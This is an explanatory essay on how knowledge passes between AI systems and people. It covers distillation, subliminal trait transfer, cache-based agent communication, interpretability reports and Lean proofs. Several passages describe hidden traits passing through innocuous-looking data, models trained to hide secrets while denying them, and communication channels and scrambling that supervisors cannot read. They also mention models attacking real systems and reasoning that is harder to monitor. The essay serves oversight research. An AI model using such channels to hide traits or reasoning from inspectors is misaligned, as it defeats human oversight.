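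A good exam result therefore shows that the student knows the subject, but not that it knows what the teacher knows. A strong student of KataGo might misjudge looped groups as KataGo does, or it might have blind spots of its own. This hardly matters to somebody who wants to play better Go, but an official who wants to predict the teacher's mistakes can't rely on the student.

### Students that people can read

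Engineers can also choose a student model that people can read. In 2017 Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton distilled a digit-recognition network into a **soft decision tree**. At each fork, the tree multiplies every pixel by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each end point has a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits. A person can print the weights at each fork as a picture and follow the most likely path through the tree.

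A tree with eight levels of forks got about 94.5% of test digits right when it learned from the labels alone, and about 96.8% when it learned from the network's probabilities. The network itself got 99.2%. Distillation closed about half of the gap, but the readable tree still made four times as many mistakes as the unreadable network. Even the tree is only partly readable, because each fork weighs 784 pixels.

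Such students are useful to banks, but *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out that a student gains little from a very accurate and very confident teacher, because the teacher's probabilities look almost like ordinary labels.

Low fidelity is a bigger problem if the tree is supposed to explain the teacher. Suppose a bank distils its loan system into a tree, and the two agree on 86% of applications. For 140 out of 1,000 applicants, the tree's reasons would support the opposite decision. The bank could find these cases by running both models, but even for the other 860, the tree may reach the same decision for a different reason. Since the GDPR requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied, the tree's reasons aren't enough. The bank could solve this by letting the tree make the decisions. The explanation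 would then be true, but the bank would make some extra mistakes.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called **subliminal learning**.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual experiment. Researchers give a teacher an instruction such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They keep only the replies that consist entirely of numbers in the right format. They then train a student, which starts as a copy of the teacher's base model, on these lists without showing it the instruction. Afterwards the student often names the owl as its favourite animal and brings up owls when asked for a short story.

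A model with two weights shows how this could happen. Suppose its score for some number is *a* + *b*, its score for "cat" is 2*a*, and teacher and student both start with *a* = *b* = 1. Training the teacher to score "cat" higher raises its *a* to 1.4, which raises its number score from 2 to 2.4. The student then trains to match that 2.4. Both weights affect the number score equally, so training raises each to 1.2, and the student's cat score rises from 2 to 2.4 without any example about cats. If the cat score were *a* − *b* instead, the same training would leave it at 0.

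Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind for students that start from the same weights as the teacher. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the shared start matters, mostly with small models. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group did. When teacher and student started from the same base model, 97% of students met this standard, and their preference typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two base models had different initial random weights and a different order of training data, 19% met it, with a typical rise of less than one point. A little transfer occurred even between models with different architectures. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between two larger models, OLMo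 and Qwen. After training on numbers from an OLMo model that preferred cats, Qwen named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before.

The way engineers train the student matters too. They often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition called a low-rank adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded that the effect was a by-product of these adapters and was strongest at medium sizes. Feng and colleagues corrected this by tuning the speed of training separately for each size, and found that the smallest adapters passed on the most. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. But students with larger adapters also acquired the trait when the researchers penalised large changes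 or supplied more data. Engineers routinely use both measures, often to keep training from changing a model too much.

### What an inspector can learn by reading the data

An inspector who read the lists of numbers would approve them. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with a random one, keeping only how often each number appeared. The new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in one family of models, but only 5% to 36% in another. Someone looking at the frequencies of three-digit numbers would be unlikely to connect them with cats.

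AI readers don't necessarily do better. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) showed GPT-5.4-mini examples from the lists and asked it to propose instructions that might have produced them. The model received a score for each proposal and could try again over many rounds. It never named the right animal in 20 attempts.

Hu and colleagues' own method named it in 18 out of 20. It relies on the fact that the lists are most probable, on average, under the instruction that produced them. If *x* is a request, *y* the teacher's reply and *s* a possible instruction, then the average of

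−log p(y | x, s)

is lowest when *s* is the true instruction, given unlimited and unfiltered data. Nobody can try every possible text, so the method first uses training to find a block of numbers that does the job of an instruction. It then asks the same model to put these numbers into words, and keeps the sentences that best predict the lists. One of the results described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". This is also a kind of distillation into readable form, and it conveys much more to a person than a decision tree with thousands of pixel weights. But the thing to recover was a few sentences long, and people had written it in the first place.

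The method found the animal even in data from which the student had learned nothing. So reading the data, however well, doesn't settle what a particular student will learn from it. Inspectors could examine the student's weights instead. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the changes in those weights, without the training data. Inspectors could also question the student about subjects the data doesn't mention, but they would have to do so in more than one setting. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, using Qwen's standard opening instruction. Half of the student's answers about animals mentioned wolves when that instruction was present, but only 13% did without it, close to the 9% before training.

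A developer who distils a medical model for a hospital may pass on more than medical knowledge, and the hospital can't rule this out by checking that every training example is about medicine. The risk is greatest when both models come from the same base, as they easily might if one developer makes both.

### Passing caches instead of text

Models can also share what they know about a task without training the student. AI agents that work together usually send each other text, which the first has to write one token at a time and the second has to read. If both are copies of the same model, the first can pass on its KV cache instead. *Agent Primitives* (2026), for example, describes a system that attaches one agent's cache to another's and renumbers the positions, and the second agent continues from there. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists nine that pass caches.

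Different models store different numbers for the same text, so they usually need a trained adapter between them. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, built one for two models that read the same question. The sharer supplies its cache, and the receiver writes the answer. For each layer *n* of the receiver, the adapter *F* computes a correction from both caches and adds it to the receiver's own:

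new cacheₙ = receiver's cacheₙ + Fₙ(receiver's cacheₙ, sharer's cache).

A switch in each layer turns the correction on or off. Training changes only the adapter, based on how well the receiver predicts the right answers. With three different sharers, the receiver's accuracy was on average 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher than when the sharer wrote it a message, and the method was about two and a half times as fast. But the adapter between two models of roughly half a billion parameters had 478 million parameters.

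These gains don't all come from the sharer's knowledge. On four tests, the receiver averaged 37.0% alone, 48.0% with a different model as sharer, and 46.4% with a second copy of itself as sharer. More than nine of the eleven points required no knowledge from another model, and probably came from the adapter's training and from processing the question twice. Fu and colleagues reasonably take the remaining 1.6 points as a sign that the other model contributed something.

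It is easier to tell what a cache has transferred if the receiver hasn't seen the question. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first tested this by deleting parts of the cache passed between two copies of one model. When the receiver could read the maths problem itself, 10 of the 288 parts were enough for 88.3% accuracy, close to the 91.7% it reached with all of them. When it had only the cache, accuracy stayed low even with 150 parts. The receiver had evidently solved the problems mostly by itself in the first case and depended on the cache's contents in the second. The paper also used a trained adapter to transfer caches between different models. When the receiver hadn't seen the question, this beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 comparisons.

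Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, gave each model part of the evidence. Communicating through caches averaged 52.4 points, compared with 48.9 for text, and was 6.8 times as fast, though text scored higher on one of the five tests. They trained only the translator between the caches. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) avoids training a translator by averaging the two caches, which works only when the caches have the same dimensions.

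Liu and colleagues acknowledge that text is "portable and interpretable". A supervisor can read a message between two agents but not a cache, although someone with the right tools can sometimes recover the text behind it. According to *Shadow in the Cache* (2025), an attacker who has an unprotected cache and the model can reconstruct what the user typed, for instance by checking which tokens produce the closest match to the cache. This weakens Fu and colleagues' suggestion that agents could protect privacy by sending caches instead of text, but a supervisor could use the same method to find out what an agent had read.

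That would not show how the agent interpreted it, and the developer could prevent the reconstruction anyway. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes a reversible scrambling of the cache that reduces such reconstructions to noise while hardly affecting the model's accuracy. A machine that can unscramble the cache can use it as well as before, but it is useless to an inspector who can't.

### Caches that stand in for documents

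An ordinary cache grows with the text, so keeping a company's entire records or a large program in one takes a lot of memory. *Cartridges* (2025) proposes training a much smaller cache to replace it. Engineers cut the documents into pieces and have the model write questions and answers about each piece. They then compare two copies of the model, one given the piece of text and one given only the small cache, called a cartridge. This is a form of distillation in which training adjusts the numbers in the cartridge, but not the model's weights, until the second copy's probabilities match the first's.

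According to *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), a cartridge is 10 to 100 times shorter than the text it replaces, so 100,000 tokens of documents could fit into 1,000 to 10,000 positions. Engineers can also combine cartridges they trained separately and ask questions about all of them.

A cartridge is even harder to read than an ordinary cache. Its numbers come from training, not from a sequence of tokens, so an attack that looks for the original tokens has nothing to match. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025), a preliminary study, suggests that the keys act mainly as routers, directing the model to the right values, and that different cartridges can share keys. This helps explain how a cartridge works but doesn't show which facts it contains.

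People can still question the model that uses the cartridge, and here they can also check its answers against the documents, because somebody has them. A developer who hands over a cartridge along with its documents gives people something to read and a quick way to search it. If the developer withholds the documents, the recipient has to trust a compressed copy that may have lost important details, such as a crucial exception in a contract.

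### Two systems that nobody understands

Under the teaching view, there is a good case for accepting a machine as the recipient. The student can do something new without the teacher. An inspector can leave a topic out of the student's training examples, as Hinton and colleagues left out the 3s, and test whether the student learns it anyway. Medical students can qualify without anyone looking inside their brains, so if a machine passes a fair exam, it seems arbitrary to deny that it has learned something just because it is a machine.

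One objection to counting distillation as explanation is that it leaves two systems nobody understands instead of one. The student may be as hard to interpret as the teacher, may disagree with it in ways nobody has listed, and may have acquired traits that its tests don't cover. If distillation counted as explanation, a developer could satisfy any disclosure rule by distilling its model into another one and keeping both.

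A student model's success can show that knowledge has moved between machines, but not that any person has gained it. To establish even the transfer, an inspector should compare the student with one that had the same training but a different teacher, and compare a model that receives another model's cache with one that receives a cache from a copy of itself. Without these comparisons, the developer could take credit for what the student would have learned anyway.

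A rule meant to let smaller companies compete may reasonably accept machine recipients. Those companies need a student model that performs well, and few will mind that they can't read it. The hospital is a harder case. Suppose its new model makes better diagnoses after distillation, but its doctors know no more than before. Patients benefit at once, but a doctor who suspects a mistake has no better grounds for overruling the model. If the rule exists to give doctors those grounds, the developer still has to teach them.

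## Can interpretability reports be trusted to say what a system knows?

If a doctor suspects that a hospital's model has made a mistake, an **interpretability report** might give her grounds for overruling it. Researchers produce these reports by examining a model's internals and describing what it represents or computes. Such reports are the main alternative to handing over the weights. A report is **faithful** if it matches what the model computes, but a faithful report may cover only a small part of the model. A report can also pass its own tests while containing no information about the model, in which case it helps the doctor no more than a file of weights would.

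### Dictionaries of features

The simplest way to read a network is one neuron at a time, where a neuron is a single unit, like the one that computed max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1). Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) explained why many researchers had given up on this. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the neuron did not seem to be a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation was **superposition**, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons.

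For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if "cat" is the pattern (1, 0), "car" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "tax" is (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron is nonzero for all three, so no single label fits it. But if we multiply the activations by the cat pattern and add up the results, we get 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for "car" or "tax". Setting negative results to zero leaves only "cat".

In a real network nobody knows the patterns beforehand. Researchers look for them with a **sparse autoencoder**, a small second network that rewrites the activations *x* as a long list of features *f* and then rebuilds them:

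f = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c.

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to zero, so that each activation uses only a few. The columns of *D* are the patterns, which together form a dictionary. Researchers, or a language model they use, then read the passages on which a feature is active and name it.

We can measure how much such a dictionary leaves out by replacing the model's activations with the rebuilt ones and seeing how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, reported that inserting one of the best dictionaries of the time at a single layer usually made a language model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Published scores tended to understate this damage. A commenter replied that the usual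 comparison, with a model whose activations are set to zero, makes the scores misleadingly high.

Suppose that zeroing the activations raises the model's loss by 10, while the dictionary raises it by 0.2. The dictionary has apparently recovered 98% of what matters. But if the original loss was 0.5 above the lowest possible, the dictionary has increased that excess to 0.7. In large language models, the excess is roughly proportional to training computation raised to the power −0.15, so a model trained with about a ninth of the computation would have an excess of 0.7. Both scores are accurate, but a developer who wanted a report to look complete would publish the 98%.

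### Attribution graphs

A dictionary can list the concepts present when a model answers a question, but it doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next. To trace those steps, researchers draw an **attribution graph**. They replace parts of the model with transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders except that they take a part's input and reproduce its output. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) does this for GPT-2, a small, old language model. It uses three transcoder designs because the attention mechanism mixes information from different words and needs separate treatment. For one prompt, researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and keep only the strongest links.

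The best-known examples come from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The paper's graph had links from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from there, together with "capital", to "Austin". The researchers tested this by replacing the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a diagram that merely looks right, which would have given no reason to expect that answer.

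Graphs can also contradict a model's own account. When the same model added 36 and 59, the graph showed one path estimating the sum and another computing its last digit. But when the model was asked how it got 95, its answer described the standard method of carrying the 1.

These graphs cover much less than the examples suggest. The researchers found them satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anything the transcoders fail to reproduce appears in the graph as error terms, which nobody can interpret.

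A graph of the whole model that holds for every prompt would be more useful, but its links between features can mislead even if every feature is right. The layers of a language model pass information through the **residual stream**, a list of numbers to which each layer adds its results. The list is too short to give each feature its own place, so the features' patterns overlap. If one feature writes the pattern (1, 0) and another reads the pattern (0.6, 0.8), the link between them has a strength of 0.6, although the two may never be active in the same text. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such links interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many links went unused across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues studied the problem in a one-layer model because there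 they could compare each link's strength with its effect on the output. A map of a large model drawn from its weights alone would contain many connections that do nothing, and a reader couldn't tell which.

### Models that describe activations in words

An alternative to reading features is to train a language model to read another model's activations. An **activation oracle** receives these lists of numbers where it would normally receive words, along with a question in plain English. Its developers train it on activations and questions whose answers they know. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that such models could recover facts that researchers had added to a target model through extra training, even when those facts didn't appear in the text the target was reading. The oracles had not been trained on activations from any model with such extra training.

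A **natural-language autoencoder** needs no known answers. One model writes a passage about an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that passage alone. They succeed if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

The describing model may add its own knowledge to the description. Suppose the hospital's model processes a record showing that a patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and has just started ibuprofen. Its activations represent only the two drugs. The describing model, which was trained on a lot of medical text, writes that the hospital's model represents a risk of bleeding. The combination does raise that risk, so the description looks right, and the doctor wrongly concludes that the hospital's model has taken the risk into account.

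*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that models used to describe a target model's activations could succeed on earlier researchers' tests without any access to the target's internals. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge rather than the target's.

An inspector should therefore run the describing model a second time with only the text that the target read. If it answers 82 out of 100 questions correctly with the activations and 78 with the text alone, the activations account for only 4 points. Asking about facts on which the two models differ also helps. If researchers teach the target that an invented drug cures hiccups, the describing model can't know this from its own training. Researchers can also give the describing model activations from when the target read about a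 different patient. If the description hardly changes, it didn't come from the activations.

The two models in a natural-language autoencoder could also develop a private code, because they are rewarded only for rebuilding the numbers accurately. The AI systems in the diamond vault did something similar when they communicated by choosing between equivalent phrasings. A passage could then be false in English and still produce an excellent rebuild. An inspector can test for this by having someone reword the passages without changing their meaning. If the rebuild becomes much worse, the information was in the wording.

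### Models with a planted secret

These methods are easier to judge when somebody knows the right answer. Cywiński and colleagues, whose *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) introduced the models that hint at a hidden word, also trained models to infer that a user is a woman and act on it while denying that they know. They gave an AI auditor the results of various methods and asked it to guess the secret. In most of the settings, the best method was to write the first words of the model's reply and let the model complete the sentence, which revealed the secret without any access to the model's internals. Methods that read activations often did better than simple questioning, but an inspector who wants to know whether an interpretability report was worth the effort has to compare it with the best simpler method, which may work better.

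On four tasks of this general kind, the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that used the target's internals, and on three of the four they matched or beat every other method.

More recently, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in specially trained models with the same neuron in the original model. Some of the trained models had hidden triggers, and others had picked up traits through subliminal learning. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour from the weights. But the auditor also needed the original model, so this check is impossible if a developer releases only the final version.

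Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget dangerous material, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge without removing it, and examining the model's neurons helps show how. A developer could honestly report that such a model fails every question about cyberattacks and mistakenly conclude that it no longer knows the answers. In this case, the model's internals contain evidence about what it knows that ordinary questioning would miss.

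Planted secrets are probably easier to find than natural ones, because training a model on one narrow thing may leave an unusually clear mark. Finke and colleagues' warning about models whose knowledge is easy to elicit therefore also applies to methods that read activations.

### How any network can seem to run any algorithm

Researchers often go further than naming concepts and report that a network carries out a particular algorithm. They usually judge such claims by the standard of **causal abstraction**. Roughly, an algorithm describes a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network.

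Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task with four inputs:

y = (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

The answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and then whether those two results are the same. Suppose the first input is A, A, B, B, for which the answer is "yes", and the second is C, D, E, E, in which the left pair doesn't match. If we run the algorithm on the first input but replace its left-hand result with the one from the second, it compares "no" with "yes" and outputs "no".

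To do the same to the network, researchers need to know where the network stores the left-hand result. They use a reversible function φ, the **alignment map**, to turn the activations *h* into a new list of numbers, and assign some places in the list to each step of the algorithm. They apply φ to the activations from both inputs, copy the places assigned to the left-hand result from the second list into the first, and use φ⁻¹ to turn the altered list back into activations. Then they run the rest of the network. The **interchange intervention accuracy** is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer, and the algorithm passes if this share is 100%.

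Researchers normally train φ to maximize this score, and they usually allow only linear maps, which multiply the activations by fixed numbers and add up the results. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists for any algorithm that solves the task correctly.

The proof relies on the fact that φ can be a gigantic lookup table. If every input produces different activations, the table can list each set of activations next to the algorithm's result at every step for that input. After a swap, φ⁻¹ has to turn the altered list back into activations. If each possible answer has some activations that lead to it, the table can pick ones that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. The network then does little more than label its inputs and display the answers. The algorithm is in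 the map, much as the chess knowledge is in the decoder that reads chess advice off the atoms of a rock.

The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
- No layer of the network gives two different inputs the same activations.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
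- The network gives the right answers to the task.

The second and third are the most doubtful. Sutter and colleagues show that an untrained transformer almost certainly satisfies the second, but only if we ignore rounding. They acknowledge that the third can fail for some network designs, though in practice language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabulary.

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists but not that training would find it, so the researchers tried to train one, using flexible maps that were themselves neural networks. In a small network trained on the matching task, linear maps did noticeably worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which researchers might take as evidence about where the network does the comparison. The difference disappeared with flexible maps. Flexible maps also reached more than 80% in networks with random, untrained weights. One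 algorithm, which copies the first input and works out the answer from that copy, stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that even their flexible maps were too small for it.

They then tested language models with between 31 and 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the models had to produce "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the name that completes the pattern. Only the two larger models learned this task. Yet the flexible maps fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, which can't do the task. A report could therefore truthfully give the algorithm a score of 100% on a model that had never been trained.

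### Restricting the map

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the score with a linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. The linear map may therefore have been measuring something real. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but admit they can't justify it formally. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they too may have learned part of it.

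The bigger problem is that a network might store something in a way a linear map can't find. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), small recurrent networks that repeat sequences store them in layered "onion" patterns that are clearly not linear, but nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a step of an algorithm this way. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default for language models, but they aren't safe to rely on if the developer has trained the model to hide something.

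Requiring the map to work in new cases helps more. When the researchers tested the flexible map on names that weren't in its training set, it did badly. But the maps had generalised to unseen examples with familiar names, so a test set that resembles the training set isn't enough. An inspector should decide how the two sets differ.

The researchers conclude that people have to choose a map case by case and may need to trade its accuracy against its complexity. A rule could at least require every report to include the same method's score on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores as well, the report describes the map rather than what the network learned. This check takes little effort, since anyone with the architecture can fill it with random weights.

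### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had made reading networks harder than it needs to be. Cammarata contends that most neurons are understandable as they are, so nobody needs to train a dictionary first. Cammarata was partly admitting a mistake, having helped to find the examples that persuaded the field otherwise. The most famous was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

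Cammarata now attributes most of the apparent muddle in that model to faults in its architecture and to weak tools. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After making ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer. Much of the remaining muddle comes from how neurons change during training. One language model's neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it mixed unrelated things.

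Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and the remaining 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how much weak activity we count and on what we call one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

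A good deal of evidence supports the general direction. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as sparse autoencoders do, and used them to trace circuits. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, had AI agents write a short description of each neuron in another Qwen model and tested the descriptions in several ways:

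| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron will respond to a passage, compared with random text | 95% right |
| Delete the neuron's strong activations and replace them with guesses based on the description | Repairs 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
| Write a text that makes the neuron respond | Stronger responses than any in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The second test is the most convincing, because the guesses replace the neuron's output inside the model. The first is easier to pass than it looks. A description such as "places in Colorado" will distinguish a passage about Denver from a random one even if the neuron really responds to ski resorts. A harder version would use passages about Colorado that don't mention skiing.

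*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron, for example, adds the name John both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

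This example supports the view that neurons are readable, but it also shows how little a correct label can convey. Someone told that the John neuron was active wouldn't know whether the model was dealing with scripture or stolen passwords. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent related concepts. A reader needs the combination of neurons to learn what the model knows about either John.

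Critics focus on this gap between the parts and the whole. *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, because researchers still understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

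Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% needn't conflict, because they measure different things. A person could know 90% of the words in a physics textbook and understand hardly any physics. Similarly, Hilton's colleagues could say what five of the sixteen neurons do in a network with 432 weights, but they failed to explain how often the network was right.

The number of parts is also a problem. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons they tested on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same 2.9% limit to measure how many neurons 23 open models need. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.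 Even if every one of those neurons had a perfect label, reading the labels for a single token at one per second would take more than three days.

Some of the neatness Goodfire found may also come from the kind of model it tested, a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts. In two other models of this kind, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the model's own router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their selectivity therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where a token's expert depends much less on what the token is. testingthewaters (2026) also points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished architectures.

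Both sides may be right about different parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that concepts share space in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not in the neurons. If so, people could read each neuron fairly easily and still have trouble following the information passed between neurons, for the reason Turner and colleagues give.

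Labels have improved, which makes it easier to hand over accurate descriptions that explain little. A developer could publish an atlas that correctly describes every neuron in its model, and recipients would have millions of true sentences but still couldn't work out why the model prefers one diagnosis to another. This problem would show up in surprise accounting, because the atlas makes the explanation much longer and may do little to reduce surprise about what the model does.

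### Smaller questions

Researchers at the leading companies no longer concentrate on explaining whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team used to aim mainly for a full account of a model's mechanisms. Overseers need the narrower work soon, because models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

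Anthropic's team now spends part of its time investigating incidents, such as attacks by models on real computer systems. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. That question is much narrower than what the model knows, and an inspector can check the answer, though they need the weights as well as the report. If the report attributes an attack to the model representing the target as a simulation, the inspector can suppress that representation, run the model again and count how often it still attacks.

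The inspector should also choose which decisions the developer has to explain. Anthropic's researchers disclosed how many of their graphs they found satisfying. A hospital's supplier with the same success rate could investigate 40 diagnoses, publish only the ten graphs that made sense, and leave the doctor thinking the model's reasoning is always that clear.

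## Is a checked result enough without understanding? AI proofs in mathematics

Interpretability reports would be easier to trust if a computer could check them line by line. A computer can check a mathematical proof this way if someone writes it in a suitable language. The recipient then doesn't have to trust the model that found the proof or the company that trained the model. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems faster than mathematicians could read the proofs. Mathematics is therefore a good place to ask whether a developer has shared knowledge by delivering a true result that nobody understands yet.

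### What Lean guarantees

The usual language for such proofs is Lean. The author writes the statement, the definitions it uses and the steps of the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Anyone can repeat the check on their own computer, even if they can't follow any of the mathematics.

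A Lean proof is much more useful to receive than a network's trace. The trace proves only that one input leads to one output, while a Lean proof can cover infinitely many cases. Unlike a weights file, a Lean proof also includes a statement, usually far shorter than the proof itself, of exactly what the recipient can now rely on.

But somebody has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Lean's natural numbers start at zero and its subtraction never goes below zero, so in Lean 2 − 3 = 0. Lean will accept a proof that *a* − *b* = 0 whenever *a* is smaller than *b*. Definitions can go wrong in the same way. If a definition of "algorithm" counted looking up the answer as taking no time, anyone could prove that every problem has a fast algorithm. According to Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, such errors matter more than possible bugs in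 Lean, which has a good track record. Reading the statement and its definitions is still much less work than reading the proof.

Lean also does little to help a reader find the main idea. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. A classic proof about algorithms that use random numbers comes down to a single formula and an argument that the formula always gives the right answer. The argument needs *nᵏ*2⁻ⁿ to be less than 1, where *n* is the length of the input. With *k* = 2 this fails for *n* = 3, because 9/8 is more than 1, so the Lean version has to treat short inputs separately. It also has to prove that a computer can evaluate the formula in a reasonable time. Fortnow left this out on paper because it is "so painfully obviously true", but it is very complicated to prove in Lean. Someone who had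 only the Lean version would have to find the one clever formula among many details that no mathematician needs.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The problem 3-SAT is to find out whether a certain kind of formula can be true. An example is

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d),

which is true if *a* and *c* are both true. With four variables there are only 16 combinations to try, but with *n* variables there are 2ⁿ. Researchers knew faster methods than trying them all, but in every one the time still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that there is some number *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ. Other researchers then used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard too.

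On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof showing that the hypothesis is false. Fortnow described them two days later in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses (the parts in brackets), OpenAI's algorithm takes time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

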